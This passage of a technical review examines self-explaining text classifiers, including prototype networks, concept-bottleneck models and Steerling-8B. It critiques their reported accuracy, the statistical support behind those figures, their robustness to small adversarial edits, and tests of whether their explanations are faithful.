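Here $g_k(x_j)$ is the share of token $j$ that goes to channel $k$, and $V$ is a learned matrix. The factor $\beta_k$, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly older tokens lose weight in the channel's average. Because averaging blurs unrelated information together, training tends to give each channel a specific topic.

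The largest Prototype Transformer is small, with 12 layers and vectors of 512 numbers, and it was trained on a dataset of about 250 million tokens. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, was 29.5, compared with 25.8 for a transformer with ordinary attention. Yordanov and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks that are mostly classification. The Prototype Transformer averaged 67.6 and the ordinary one 71.6, but their scores on SST-2 were closer, at 90.0 and 90.8 percent.

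GPT-5.1 rated how clearly each prototype's main theme stood out, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 6.5, compared with 5.9 for the best sparse autoencoder features from the ordinary model and 3.2 for a baseline without real structure. But the prototypes covered an average of 3.9 unrelated themes each. Disabling a prototype that responds to female terms lowered the probability of "women" by up to 16.6 percent and hardly affected other predictions.

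These tests cover next-word prediction, not the fine-tuned classifiers. The prototypes' outputs also pass through further opaque layers before reaching the head, so they do not provide a list of contributions for each label.

### Guide Labs' 8-billion-parameter model

The company Guide Labs combines named concepts with pretraining. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe a concept module between the transformer and the output layer. It estimates which known and unknown concepts are present and adds up their learned vectors:

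$$\bar h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j$$

The $k_i$ are activations of named concepts, the $u_j$ are activations of concepts without names, and $K_i$ and $U_j$ are their vectors. The output layer receives $\bar h$ instead of the original hidden vector, so each logit is an exact sum over concepts. The unnamed concepts usually outnumber the named ones, so an explanation should report how much of the logit the unnamed concepts contribute. A loss term discourages the two groups from varying together, but it penalizes only linear relationships.

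The concept labels apply to chunks of text, so the model has to infer which tokens express a concept. If $p_t$ is the probability that token $t$ expresses it, the probability that the chunk does is $1 - \prod_t (1 - p_t)$. Nine tokens with probability 0.1 each give 0.61, so the model can match a positive label without giving any token a high probability.

The full model, Steerling-8B, has more than 33,000 named concepts, whose labels came from a separate model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The concept module accounts for 4 percent of the parameters. In smaller experiments, the module reduced performance by a roughly constant amount as the models grew,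 while concept detection and the separation between named and unnamed parts improved.

The released design may have a bypass like PRISM's. According to the step list in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), Steerling-8B subtracts concept information from the token vectors to get a remainder, then adds concept information back. If it adds back exactly what it subtracted, the result is the original vector, and the concepts describe the output without restricting it.

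An outside test on a classification problem was discouraging. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked Steerling-8B to assess 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a medical hazard. It detected 51. In the 132 hazard cases written by physicians, it caught 47 and missed 85. They then tried to correct it through the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard:

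| Change | Missed hazards corrected, of 85 | Correct detections lost, of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off hazard concepts | 17 | 25 |
| Switch off random concepts | 26 | 29 |

Switching off the hazard concepts gave the best result of the five fixed settings tested for them, even though it should have made the model miss more hazards. The changes seem to have disrupted the model generally rather than specifically altering how it represents hazards. The test relied on keywords in free-text answers, so it is weak evidence of how a classification head trained on the same concepts would perform.

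### Choosing between the designs

Named concepts are the best choice when users already know which considerations should matter and want to adjust them. In that case, CB-LLM without step 3 is the best starting point despite some loss of accuracy, because its scores are more likely to measure the concepts they are named after. ECO-Concept suits tasks where nobody can list the concepts in advance, and ClassifSAE suits a classifier that is already in use. The one advantage prototypes keep over all three methods is that readers can check them against actual training texts.

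The pretrained designs are harder to justify for a dedicated classifier. PRISM and the Prototype Transformer require new pretraining, and Steerling-8B is about 80 times the size of BERT. None of the three has yet been shown to produce explanations that help with a trained text classifier.

| Design | Readable unit | Labels beyond the class labels | Place on the decision path | Encoder training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
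| SelfExplain | Phrases | None | Beside it | Fine-tuning |
| PROTOTEX | Training texts near prototypes | None | On it | Fine-tuning |
| CB-LLM | Named concepts | Automatic, from a sentence encoder | On it | Fine-tuning |
| ECO-Concept | Highlighted words with a summary | None, but uses GPT-4o feedback | On it | Fine-tuning |
| LICEM without annotation | Named concepts with weights for each text | Automatic, from Mixtral | On it, but the weights can bypass the concepts | None |
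| ClassifSAE | Features with example texts | None | Beside it, unless the reconstruction replaces the hidden vector | None |
| PRISM | Prototypes with favored words and training contexts | None | Exact split of the output, but removable | Pretraining from scratch |
| Prototype Transformer | Channels with example texts | None | On it, in every layer | Pretraining from scratch |
| Steerling-8B | Named and unnamed concepts | Automatic, for the pretraining text | On it as first described, possibly with a bypass | None to use the released model |

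## Measuring the cost in accuracy and the effect on robustness

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions…*, Rudin (2019) calls the widely assumed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She argues that on structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of past arrests, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. She also reasons that when many models fit the same data almost equally well, at least one is probably interpretable.

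Papers on self-explaining text classifiers often cite Rudin and report that their own models lose no accuracy. However, raw text is not structured data, and most of these classifiers keep an opaque encoder. Their results can therefore show only whether adding an explanation component to an encoder makes it less accurate.

### Each classifier against its own encoder

The right baseline for a self-explaining classifier is the same encoder with an ordinary classification head. The table gives accuracy in percent, or F1 where marked. In both RTE and MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, but RTE has about 2,500 training pairs and MNLI about 393,000. Yahoo contains questions on ten topics, and Hallmarks of Cancer contains 1,852 medical abstracts.

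| Classifier and encoder | Task | Ordinary head | With explanation component | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfExplain, RoBERTa | SST-2 | 94.8 | 95.1 | +0.3 |
| SelfExplain, XLNet | TREC-6, six question types | 96.6 | 96.4 | −0.2 |
| PROTOTEX, BART-large | Propaganda (F1) | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| PROTOTEX, simple version | Propaganda (F1) | 75 | 62 | −13 |
| proto-lm, BERT-large | RTE | 70.1 | 76.2 | +6.1 |
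| proto-lm, BART-large | MNLI | 90.2 | 89.3 | −0.9 |
| proto-lm, BioGPT | Hallmarks of Cancer (F1) | 85.1 | 82.8 | −2.3 |
| GAProtoNet, RoBERTa-large | IMDb | 96.4 | 96.5 | +0.1 |
| GAProtoNet, RoBERTa-large | Yahoo | 75.5 | 73.8 | −1.7 |
| ProtoLens, MPNet | IMDb | 84.6 | 90.3 | +5.7 |
| ProtoLens, MPNet | Hotel reviews | 96.1 | 96.3 | +0.2 |

Most differences are small, and the table has as many gains as losses. Gains are more common in the full results. SelfExplain with five retrieved phrases beats its encoder in 9 of 10 comparisons, Proto-lm in 20 of 32 (with three ties), and GAProtoNet with four attention heads in 11 of 15.

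These models should be nearly as accurate as ordinary classifiers, since SelfExplain's explanation layers lie beside the decision path and a linear head on squared distances can match an ordinary linear head. Accuracy can still fall when training goes badly, as it did for the simple version of PROTOTEX. For the propaganda sentences alone, Das and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.40 for the simple version, 0.64 for the full one and 0.65 for ordinary BART-large.

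The losses mostly occur on harder tasks. Proto-lm is worse than the ordinary classifier on MNLI with all five encoders, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. GAProtoNet loses 1.7 points on Yahoo with both XLNet and RoBERTa-large. With only one attention head, it loses 3.2 points on Yahoo with RoBERTa-large and is worse than the ordinary classifier in 13 of 15 comparisons.

On Hallmarks of Cancer, proto-lm gained 0.8 points with one medical encoder, PubMedBERT, and lost 2.3 with the other, BioGPT. The BioGPT loss is more than five times the spread Xie and colleagues report across runs, so it is hard to dismiss as noise. They nevertheless conclude from these results that interpretability did not reduce performance. For a task with many labels or specialized vocabulary, a loss of one to three points is a reasonable assumption until a test on the actual data shows otherwise.

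### Test-set size and random seeds

An accuracy difference of a few tenths of a point can reflect only a few texts. Rajagopal and colleagues measured SST-2 accuracy on the development set, which has 872 sentences, so SelfExplain's gain of 0.3 points means it classified two or three more sentences correctly. On TREC-6, it classified one fewer of the 500 questions correctly.

When two classifiers label the same texts, only the texts on which exactly one of them is right can separate them. If the new classifier alone is right on $b$ texts and the old one alone on $c$, a simple test statistic is:

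$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

Values of $z$ beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose the two SST-2 classifiers disagree on 20 sentences, and one is right on 11 of them and the other on 9. Then $z$ is 0.45, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The split would have to be at least 15 to 5 for $z$ to exceed 2, which is an accuracy difference of 1.1 points.

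The largest gain in the table, 6.1 points on RTE, also has weaker statistical support than proto-lm's 0.9-point loss on MNLI. If both RTE scores come from the development set of 277 pairs, the gain is 17 pairs, or 1.6 standard errors if the scores are treated as independent. The MNLI development set has 9,815 pairs, so the loss there is about 88 pairs, or 2.1 standard errors under the same assumption.

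Accuracy also varies with the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training texts. Xie and colleagues average over five runs and report spreads such as ±0.02, but the unit is unclear. It can't be percentage points on RTE's development set, where one pair is worth 0.36 points. If four runs agreed and the fifth got one more pair right, the standard deviation would already be at least 0.14. If the spreads are fractions, ±0.02 means two percentage points, more than most of the differences between proto-lm and its encoders. Wen and colleagues also ran each model five times but published only the averages.

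### Development sets and unequal tuning

A development set is used to choose settings, so scores on it favor models for which more settings were tried. Rajagopal and colleagues tried four values for each of SelfExplain's two loss weights and reported the best configuration. If they tried all 16 combinations and the weights made no real difference, the best result would be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, choosing the best result would by itself produce an apparent gain of about 0.5 points. The effect would be smaller if they chose the settings on other data.

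They list 68,222 training sentences for SST-2, while Sourati and colleagues list 67,349. The difference of 873 is almost exactly the size of the development set. The larger number may just be a count of both sets together, since a model that had trained on the development sentences would probably score well above 95 percent on them. Anyone reproducing the result should still check that the two sets don't overlap.

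Proto-lm's comparison with its baselines probably mixes test-set and development-set scores. Xie and colleagues took most baselines from earlier papers, and their four BERT-large baselines on GLUE tasks other than WNLI match the original BERT paper's scores on GLUE's hidden test set. Proto-lm's own scores seem to come from the development sets. On WNLI, a small GLUE task about pronouns, proto-lm's scores of 47.9 and 56.3 percent correspond to 34 and 40 correct answers out of 71, the size of the development set. Always giving the more common answer also scores 56.3 percent, so proto-lm's ties with RoBERTa on this task don't show whether prototypes reduce accuracy.

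Taking baselines from earlier work also leads to unequal tuning. Xie and colleagues tuned the number of prototypes, $K$ and the loss weights for proto-lm, while most of the models they compared it with kept settings that other researchers had chosen years earlier.

Another problem with comparing prototype models is that the result can depend mainly on the encoder. Wen and colleagues report that GAProtoNet with RoBERTa-large beats PROTOTEX by 4.1 points on IMDb, but with the much smaller DistilBERT its lead is only 0.4 points. On a set of tweets with four emotion labels, the same change of encoder reduces the lead from 6.6 points to less than 0.2.

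### ProtoLens on IMDb

Wei and Zhu report that, on all five datasets, ProtoLens beats every baseline, including an ordinary model based on the transformer MPNet. They repeat in the abstract of the 2025 version that it outperforms "non-interpretable baselines". The strongest evidence for this seems to be the result on IMDb, where ProtoLens scores 90.3 percent and MPNet scores 84.6 percent.

The weak point is the MPNet score. A bag-of-words model, which weights each word separately and ignores word order, reached 87.7 percent in the same experiment. A well-trained transformer should beat it easily, and transformers in other papers do:

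| Classifier on IMDb | Accuracy (percent) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet baseline | 84.6 | Wei and Zhu |
| Bag of words | 87.7 | Wei and Zhu |
| ProtoLens | 90.3 | Wei and Zhu |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 91.3 | Xie and colleagues |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 92.9 | Wen and colleagues |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 95.6 | Xie and colleagues |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 96.4 | Wen and colleagues |

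The data seem to match closely enough for this comparison. Wei and Zhu describe IMDb's standard division into 25,000 training and 25,000 test reviews, and set aside a tenth of the training reviews for validation. Wen and colleagues use the public version of the same dataset, and Xie and colleagues cite the same original source. Wei and Zhu don't state that the 90.3 percent comes from the test reviews, but even on 2,500 validation reviews its standard error would be only 0.6 points. The 5.3-point gap between ProtoLens and the lower RoBERTa-large score is far too large to be sampling noise, and it means that ProtoLens makes 2.2 times as many errors as RoBERTa-large.

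RoBERTa-large is a bigger encoder than MPNet, so interpretability doesn't account for the whole gap. BERT-base is about the same size as MPNet, and ProtoLens scores one point below it. A fair test would fine-tune MPNet with an ordinary head, using the same range of learning rates and number of training passes as for ProtoLens. Wei and Zhu write that they represent the text with pretrained MPNet embeddings in all experiments, but they don't state whether they fine-tuned the baseline. If they trained only a head on fixed embeddings, most of the 5.7-point gain could come from training the encoder.

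Readers should also check which version of a model produced the main reported accuracy. ProtoLens needs 40 prototypes to reach 90.3 percent on IMDb, but the IMDb prototypes that Wei and Zhu list come from a model with ten. With ten prototypes, accuracy is 88.4 percent, only 0.7 points above the bag-of-words model. On Yelp, the ten-prototype model scores 93.1 percent, below even the MPNet baseline at 95.0 percent.

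### Classifiers without an opaque encoder

A classifier that people can read from input to label tests Rudin's claim more closely. Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026) use one in *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines*. It learns rules that each list words that must be present or absent. For example, a rule might require both "parliament" and "election" to be present. Each rule votes for or against a label, and the model picks the label with the highest net vote.

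Such rules miss synonyms, so Gao and colleagues ask GPT-4o for typical reasons behind each label, such as "positive because of the plot", and have it write 200 short texts for each reason. One rule model learns which words go with each reason and adds those words to the real texts. A second rule model then learns to classify the enriched texts. After training, the system needs neither a large language model nor an encoder.

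| Accuracy (percent) | AG News | Reuters, 8 topics | Reuters, 52 topics | IMDb | SST-2 | Hallmarks of Cancer (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 89.6 | 93.7 | 87.0 | 85.3 | 75.5 | 73.4 |
| Rules | 88.3 | 96.2 | 84.6 | 90.6 | 75.6 | 77.4 |
| Rules with GPT-4o's help | 93.1 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.2 | 81.9 |
| BERT | 94.8 | 97.5 | 94.3 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 82.9 |

Rudin's claim holds up well for news topics, where single words reveal a lot about the topic. It fails on SST-2, whose short sentences contain few words for the rules to use. The improved rule model makes about 2.5 times as many errors there as BERT. Aug-Linear, the additive n-gram model described earlier, also scored 4 to 6 points lower than BERT. On IMDb, even the plain rule model scores slightly higher than ProtoLens, which is a reason to try simple models before adding prototypes to a transformer.

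Gao and colleagues averaged their model's scores over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.4 points. They took all the other scores from earlier papers, which reported no spread, and acknowledge that they therefore could not test for significance. The rules are also less transparent than they look, because an explanation may cite a word that the reviewer never wrote. For the review "A crazy ride with a twisted ending", the system adds words such as "plot" and "storyline", and a rule that requires "plot" then counts towards a positive label.

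### Comparison with large language models

Developers can also skip training and ask a large language model for the label. Sourati and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama 3 the labels but no examples, and compared them with small classifiers with all but the last encoder layer frozen. Their version of DBPedia has nine categories.

| Accuracy (percent) | AG News | DBPedia | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, ordinary head | 93.8 | 91.4 | 97.5 |
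| BART, prototypes | 93.5 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| GPT-4o | 71.4 | 68.4 | 99.4 |
| Llama 3 | 68.2 | 49.8 | 93.6 |

GPT-4o's low scores on DBPedia are probably due more to unfamiliar labels than to misreading the text. The dataset labels court cases such as *Rasul v. Bush* "UnitOfWork", a category a model can't be expected to guess from its name. A trained classifier learns this convention from thousands of examples. On IMDb, where labels such as "positive" have their ordinary meaning, GPT-4o beat all the small classifiers.

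Both large models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so their scores are a lower limit on what to expect from current models. On a task with familiar labels, a current large model is probably at least as accurate as a small classifier. It can also learn many labeling conventions from examples or written definitions in the prompt. The main reasons to train a small classifier are then speed, cost, and control over how it reaches its labels.

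*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) adds auditability as a reason to prefer small encoders in regulated uses, even when accuracy is comparable. It argues that a large model's label can change with the wording of the prompt and that its written justification may not be faithful. This is a fair concern about prompting, but the paper's evidence for the encoders is that post-hoc attribution methods work on them, and those methods don't make the encoders' decisions transparent either.

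In these comparisons, the choice of model affects accuracy more than adding prototypes does. On IMDb, adding prototypes to BART lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, while ordinary BART scores 1.9 points below GPT-4o. In the results of Xie and colleagues, moving from BERT-base to RoBERTa-large raises MNLI accuracy by 5.6 points, while adding prototypes changes it by at most 0.9. A gap of a few tenths is therefore rarely a good reason to reject a self-explaining classifier. Gaps of two or three points, as on Yahoo and Hallmarks of Cancer, still matter, because a two-point drop means 20,000 more errors a day for a service that sorts a million messages daily.

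### Robustness to small edits

A classifier can be accurate on clean text and still change its label when a typo is added or a word is replaced with a synonym. Sourati and colleagues tested whether prototypes make classifiers more robust to such edits. They used five automatic methods that make small changes to characters or words, intended to preserve the meaning. They applied these methods to classifiers based on BART, BERT and Electra for three datasets. The attack success rate is the percentage of correctly labeled texts for which a method finds an edit that changes the label to a wrong one.

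The prototype classifiers had a lower success rate than the ordinary classifiers in all 45 combinations of method, encoder and dataset. For BERT on IMDb, the rate under one method was 99.9 percent with the ordinary classifier and 79.8 percent with the prototype classifier. The table shows the published rates averaged over the five methods, with the ordinary classifier before the arrow and the prototype classifier after it.

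| Attack success rate (percent) | AG News | DBPedia | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 46 → 34 | 37 → 23 | 85 → 53 |
| BERT | 60 → 40 | 31 → 21 | 89 → 60 |
| Electra | 72 → 43 | 44 → 18 | 73 → 48 |

These are large improvements, but the comparison favors the prototype classifiers. Sourati and colleagues varied the number of prototypes, three loss weights and the distance measure, which gives 270 possible settings per encoder, and reported the setting with the best robustness. Someone building a classifier can't count on finding that setting, because the best setting against one kind of edit may not be the best against another.

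The advantage of prototype classifiers is less clear when results are averaged over all settings. Attacks still succeeded less often against them, but the study also measured how many words an attack had to change before the label flipped. By this measure, prototype classifiers were more robust in 71 percent of cases with the best settings but in only 31 percent on average.

Results were similar for a fixed collection of edited texts that had already fooled three other models. Prototype classifiers were more accurate than ordinary ones in 94 percent of cases with the best settings, but in only 31 percent on average. With typical settings, prototypes therefore reduced robustness to these texts more often than they improved it.

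Adversarial training, which adds edited texts to the training data, usually helped more than prototypes. It beat them in 71 percent of the cases on the fixed collection, even though the prototype classifiers had their best settings. One method's edits to DBPedia texts reduced the ordinary BART classifier's accuracy to 55.5 percent, compared with 65.0 percent for the prototype classifier and 84.0 percent for the adversarially trained one. Prototypes need no extra data, and using 16 of them lengthens training by at most about 5 percent. Adversarial training is still the better starting point for robustness, and the reason to choose prototypes is the explanations they provide. The study did not test the two together.

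Sourati and colleagues also report that prototype classifiers are more robust than GPT-4o and Llama 3. They base this on accuracy after editing, which also counts errors a model would have made without the edits. On AG News, GPT-4o scored 71.4 percent on the original texts and averaged 72.0 percent on the edited ones, while the BART prototype classifier went from 93.5 to 78.2 percent. The original and edited texts may differ in difficulty, but these results give no evidence that the edits reduced GPT-4o's accuracy more.

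Some of the edits also changed the meaning. In one published example, a text about a sixth-century Welsh saint became one about a "street of North Wales", and the classifier changed its label from "Agent", the category for people, to "Place". This counts as an error in the study, although the new label fits the edited text. The explanation was useful here because the two most influential prototypes changed from ones near texts about people to ones near texts about places.

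Two prototypes were too few for robustness, but the attack success rate stayed roughly stable from four prototypes up to the maximum of 64. Tight clustering had a clearer effect. The classifiers became easier to fool when Sourati and colleagues gave a high weight to $\mathcal{L}_{p2}$, the loss that pulls every text towards its nearest prototype. This loss also helps the prototypes cover the training data, so a builder who raises its weight to get better explanations should measure robustness again.

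## Testing whether the explanation describes the decision

A classifier can be accurate and hard to fool even though its explanations don't describe the computation that produces its labels. No single test can rule this out. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because every test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and conclusions vary between tasks and models. A reviewer should therefore run several tests, starting by reading the code to trace the decision path. This takes the least effort and determines what the later results can show.

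### Tracing the decision path

The reviewer starts with the deletion test from the first section. SelfExplain fails it, so later tests can only show that its phrases correlate with the label. PROTOTEX passes, so the reviewer next saves its distances and weights for a few texts, adds up the contributions, and checks that the totals match the logits except for rounding.

Das and colleagues call PROTOTEX's explanations "faithful by design" because a linear layer connects the prototypes directly to the prediction. That is correct for the step from distances to label, but the linear layer does not guarantee faithfulness in two other steps that affect what a user reads. The encoder places the text near some prototypes, and projection chooses a training text to represent each prototype.

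Suppose a classifier has learned that reviews containing "but" are usually negative. Its encoder could place every such review close to the prototype for long waits. The head would then use that closeness, and the contributions would add up exactly. A reader would still get the wrong reason, because the classifier reacted to "but" rather than to a long wait.

Xie and colleagues describe proto-lm as a white-box framework with a transparent decision process, but they weaken this claim considerably in their limitations section. They write that its interpretability is "constrained by the interpretability of the foundational language model", and that what a learned prototype means in text is still an open research question. Friedrich and colleagues also had trouble interpreting prototypes for short word sequences. Projection did not work for these, so they show the nearest training words only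 as an approximation.

### Sufficiency and the FRESH procedure

The next test asks whether the explanation alone is enough to recover the label. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, introduced a procedure called FRESH, which has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and score every token in each text, for example by attention or gradients.
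2. Keep only the highest-scoring tokens, up to a fixed share of the text.
3. Train a new classifier on the kept tokens and the correct labels, and test it on texts shortened in the same way.

Jain and colleagues designed this method to build classifiers. The kept tokens are a faithful explanation of the new classifier in the sense that it never receives any other text. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens do not show why the extractor chose them or how the new classifier uses them.

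Rajagopal and colleagues evaluate SelfExplain with FRESH. They replace FRESH's first two steps with SelfExplain's own phrases, using at most two per text and at most 20 percent of the text's length. The table gives the results on movie-review sentences.

| Text given to the new classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| SelfExplain, retrieved training phrases | 0.93 |
| Full text | 0.90 |
| SelfExplain, phrases from the input | 0.84 |
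| Tokens with the most attention | 0.81 |
| Tokens chosen by the rationale model of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola | 0.74 |
| Tokens with the largest gradients | 0.68 |

The rows without SelfExplain match the numbers in the FRESH paper, which suggests that Rajagopal and colleagues copied them instead of rerunning the methods. The FRESH paper reports these numbers as F1 scores, but Rajagopal and colleagues call them accuracies. The two measures differ little when the two labels are about equally common.

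SelfExplain leads in this table, but the third step doesn't use its own classifier. The new classifier learns from the correct labels, so a high score means that the phrases predict the right answer but doesn't show that SelfExplain used them. A reviewer can test that more directly by training the new classifier on SelfExplain's predicted labels, including the wrong ones.

The table also lacks a row for random phrases. Jain and colleagues included such a control when they asked people to label movie reviews from about 30 percent of the text. People were right 92 percent of the time with the best continuous snippets from FRESH and 84 percent of the time with random continuous snippets of the same length. Most of the apparent sufficiency therefore arose because almost any third of a long review shows whether the reviewer liked the film.

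### How an explanation can leak the label

The retrieved phrases score higher than the full text, although they don't come from it. Rajagopal and colleagues suggest that the phrases are relevant enough to help disambiguate the input. A simpler explanation is that they reveal the classifier's answer.

SelfExplain retrieves phrases with the text embedding, which already separates the labels well. Positive and negative texts therefore tend to retrieve different phrases, and the new classifier only has to learn which phrases come with which label. In the extreme case, the layer could return "on a Tuesday" for every text the encoder places on the positive side and "in the lobby" for every other text. A classifier trained on these phrases would do as well as SelfExplain, even though the phrases would be worthless as explanations.

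This would also explain why the score is higher than with full text. The retrieved phrases depend on SelfExplain's encoder, while the 0.90 comes from a separate classifier that may be weaker. But beating the full text does not prove a leak, because removing irrelevant words can make a task slightly easier. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023), a FRESH classifier given only selected words from Yelp reviews scored 97.1, compared with 96.9 for the full text.

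A reviewer can distinguish the two explanations by having a sentiment classifier trained only on ordinary sentences label the retrieved phrases. It should do nearly as well as the FRESH classifier if the phrases work through their meaning, but much worse if they work as a code. Many of the retrieved phrases contradict their texts, which suggests a code.

Phrases taken from the input can leak the label too. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) gives a formal definition. In simplified notation, a method that selects part $x_S$ of a text does not leak the label $y$ if:

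$$P(y \mid x_S,\ \text{the method selected } S) = P(y \mid x_S)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70 percent of reviews containing "the service was slow" are negative. If a method highlights this phrase only after the classifier has predicted a negative label, perhaps 95 percent of the reviews where it is highlighted are negative. The extra 25 percentage points come from how the method selects the phrase rather than from the words in it.

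SelfExplain's local scores can have this problem because they measure support for the predicted label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that explanations computed from the predicted class can leak that class and omit features that count against it. For the soup review, such an explanation would show the slow service and leave out the good soup. A new classifier would then recover the label more easily than from the whole review, so some of the 0.84 may come from this one-sided selection.

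The positions of the selected words can carry information about a model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trained a network to predict the decision from the pattern of selected and unselected positions, without any words. On SST-2, where guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, the network reached 60 to 63 percent for two models that train the selector and the classifier together, and 52 percent for FRESH. On AG News, where guessing gives 25 percent, it reached 41 to 42 percent for the jointly trained models and 35 percent for FRESH. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, these results don't prove that the models use the signal, but nothing in the models' design prevents it.

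### Removing phrases

Removal tests delete the text that an explanation highlights and measure how the model's output changes. Rajagopal and colleagues deleted the top phrases from 50 SST-2 sentences. On the shortened sentences, SelfExplain's accuracy fell by about 14 percent and human labelers' accuracy fell by 7 percent.

This is some evidence that the phrase scores have the right sign. If they were inverted, deleting the top phrases should have strengthened the predictions. But 14 percent of 50 sentences is only seven sentences, and the 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 26 percent. The test also has no control that deletes a random phrase of the same length, and any deletion from a short sentence can affect the prediction.

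The published examples show why that control matters. One sentence says that the acting, costumes, music, cinematography and sound are all astounding. Deleting "the acting" changed the classifier's label from positive to negative, although "astounding" was still there. Deleting "the emotions" from "the emotions are raw and will strike a nerve" had the same effect. Neither phrase expresses an opinion, so the classifier may have reacted to the broken grammar. People cope better with broken sentences, which may also explain why their accuracy fell only half as much.

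Fanconi and colleagues ran a removal test on their prototype classifier for short movie reviews. They highlighted the words that contributed most to a text's similarity to its three most important prototypes. Deleting these words lowered the probability of the predicted label by 52.9 percentage points on average, while keeping only them lowered it by 2.6 points. For the rationale model of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, the figures were 19.1 and 5.8 points.

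These results are strong, with two qualifications. First, the method picks the words whose deletion lowers the similarity most, so it selects for nearly the same effect that the test measures. Second, some of the drop may come from the unnatural text that deletion leaves. A probability can't exceed 1, so a drop of 52.9 points means that the classifier gave the original label an average probability below one half on the shortened texts. On average it leaned towards the other label, whereas removing a review's strongest words should leave it undecided.

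### Removing prototypes

Xie and colleagues apply the same idea to prototypes. To measure comprehensiveness, they zero the weights of the $k$ percent of prototypes most similar to a text, for $k$ from 1 to 50, and compute the relative change in the logit of the predicted label. To measure sufficiency, they keep only those prototypes. As $k$ grows, comprehensiveness generally rises and sufficiency falls, which they take as evidence of faithfulness.

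For a linear head, most of this follows from arithmetic. Let $z$ be the logit of the predicted label and $z_S$ the sum of the contributions from the selected prototypes $S$. Proto-lm's published formula has no bias term, so removing $S$ leaves exactly $z - z_S$:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{z - (z - z_S)}{z} = \frac{z_S}{z}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{z - z_S}{z} = 1 - \text{comprehensiveness}$$

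Suppose four prototypes contribute 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to a logit of 2.0. Removing the largest contribution gives a comprehensiveness of 0.5, while removing the smallest gives 0.05. Keeping only the largest gives a sufficiency of 0.5. These values can be calculated from the list of contributions alone, and the two measures always add up to 1 for the same prototypes, so either one determines the other.

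The test is informative because Xie and colleagues rank prototypes by similarity, not contribution, and a prototype could be very similar to a text but still have a weight near zero. Their results show that the similar prototypes also tend to be the influential ones, which matters for an interface that displays the five most similar.

However, the test doesn't involve the prototype texts that users read. Replacing each of them with a random sentence would not change the comprehensiveness or sufficiency scores.

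Friedrich and colleagues instead measured accuracy after removing the most important of their ten prototypes for each movie review. Accuracy fell from 80.1 to 69.7 percent with SBERT as the encoder and from 84.6 to 49.9 percent with GPT-2. They conclude that the prototypes contribute faithfully. Some drop is inevitable, because the procedure removes the best evidence for the predicted label and keeps all the evidence against it. But with GPT-2, the top prototype decides so many labels that accuracy without it is no better than guessing, so showing only that prototype omits little that would change the label.

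They also report comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores for words, but they computed these by deleting or keeping the words that human annotators had marked as reasons. The scores therefore measure whether the classifier depends on the same words as people, but don't test the model's own explanations.

### Agreement between layers

Rajagopal and colleagues also report that SelfExplain's global layer agrees with the head 100 percent of the time on SST-2, compared with 96.6 percent for the local layer. They conclude that the phrases lead to the same predictions the model makes.

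Any accurate classifiers can be expected to agree on most texts. If two two-label classifiers are each right 95 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 90.5 percent of texts. SelfExplain's layers also share an encoder and train on the same labels, so their errors should overlap, which would raise agreement further. A second ordinary head added to the same text embedding would agree with the first almost perfectly without explaining anything about it.

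A small classifier can recover the predicted label from the phrases 100 percent of the time, even though the phrases often contradict that label, which supports the suspicion of a leak.

### Whether similar vectors mean similar texts

A prototype explanation presents two texts as alike, but the classifier measures likeness between vectors, while people judge it by meaning. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether the two match in ProtoPNet, an image classifier from *This Looks Like That* (2018). ProtoPNet compares patches of a photograph with prototypes, each projected onto a patch of a training image from the prototype's class. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that people can understand these explanations only if the network's similarity scores match what looks similar to people. They found patches that the network scored as similar but that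 look different to people, and patches that look similar to people but that the network scored as different.

In one experiment, researchers altered photographs of birds with noise too faint for people to notice. They wanted the network to find a prototype in the wrong place, such as a bird's head on its stomach. They tried this for the five most similar prototypes in each of 200 correctly classified photographs. It worked for at least one prototype in 99.5 percent of the photographs with one encoder and 93.0 percent with another. The species label stayed correct in the examples they show, so a user checking only the labels would not have noticed the change.

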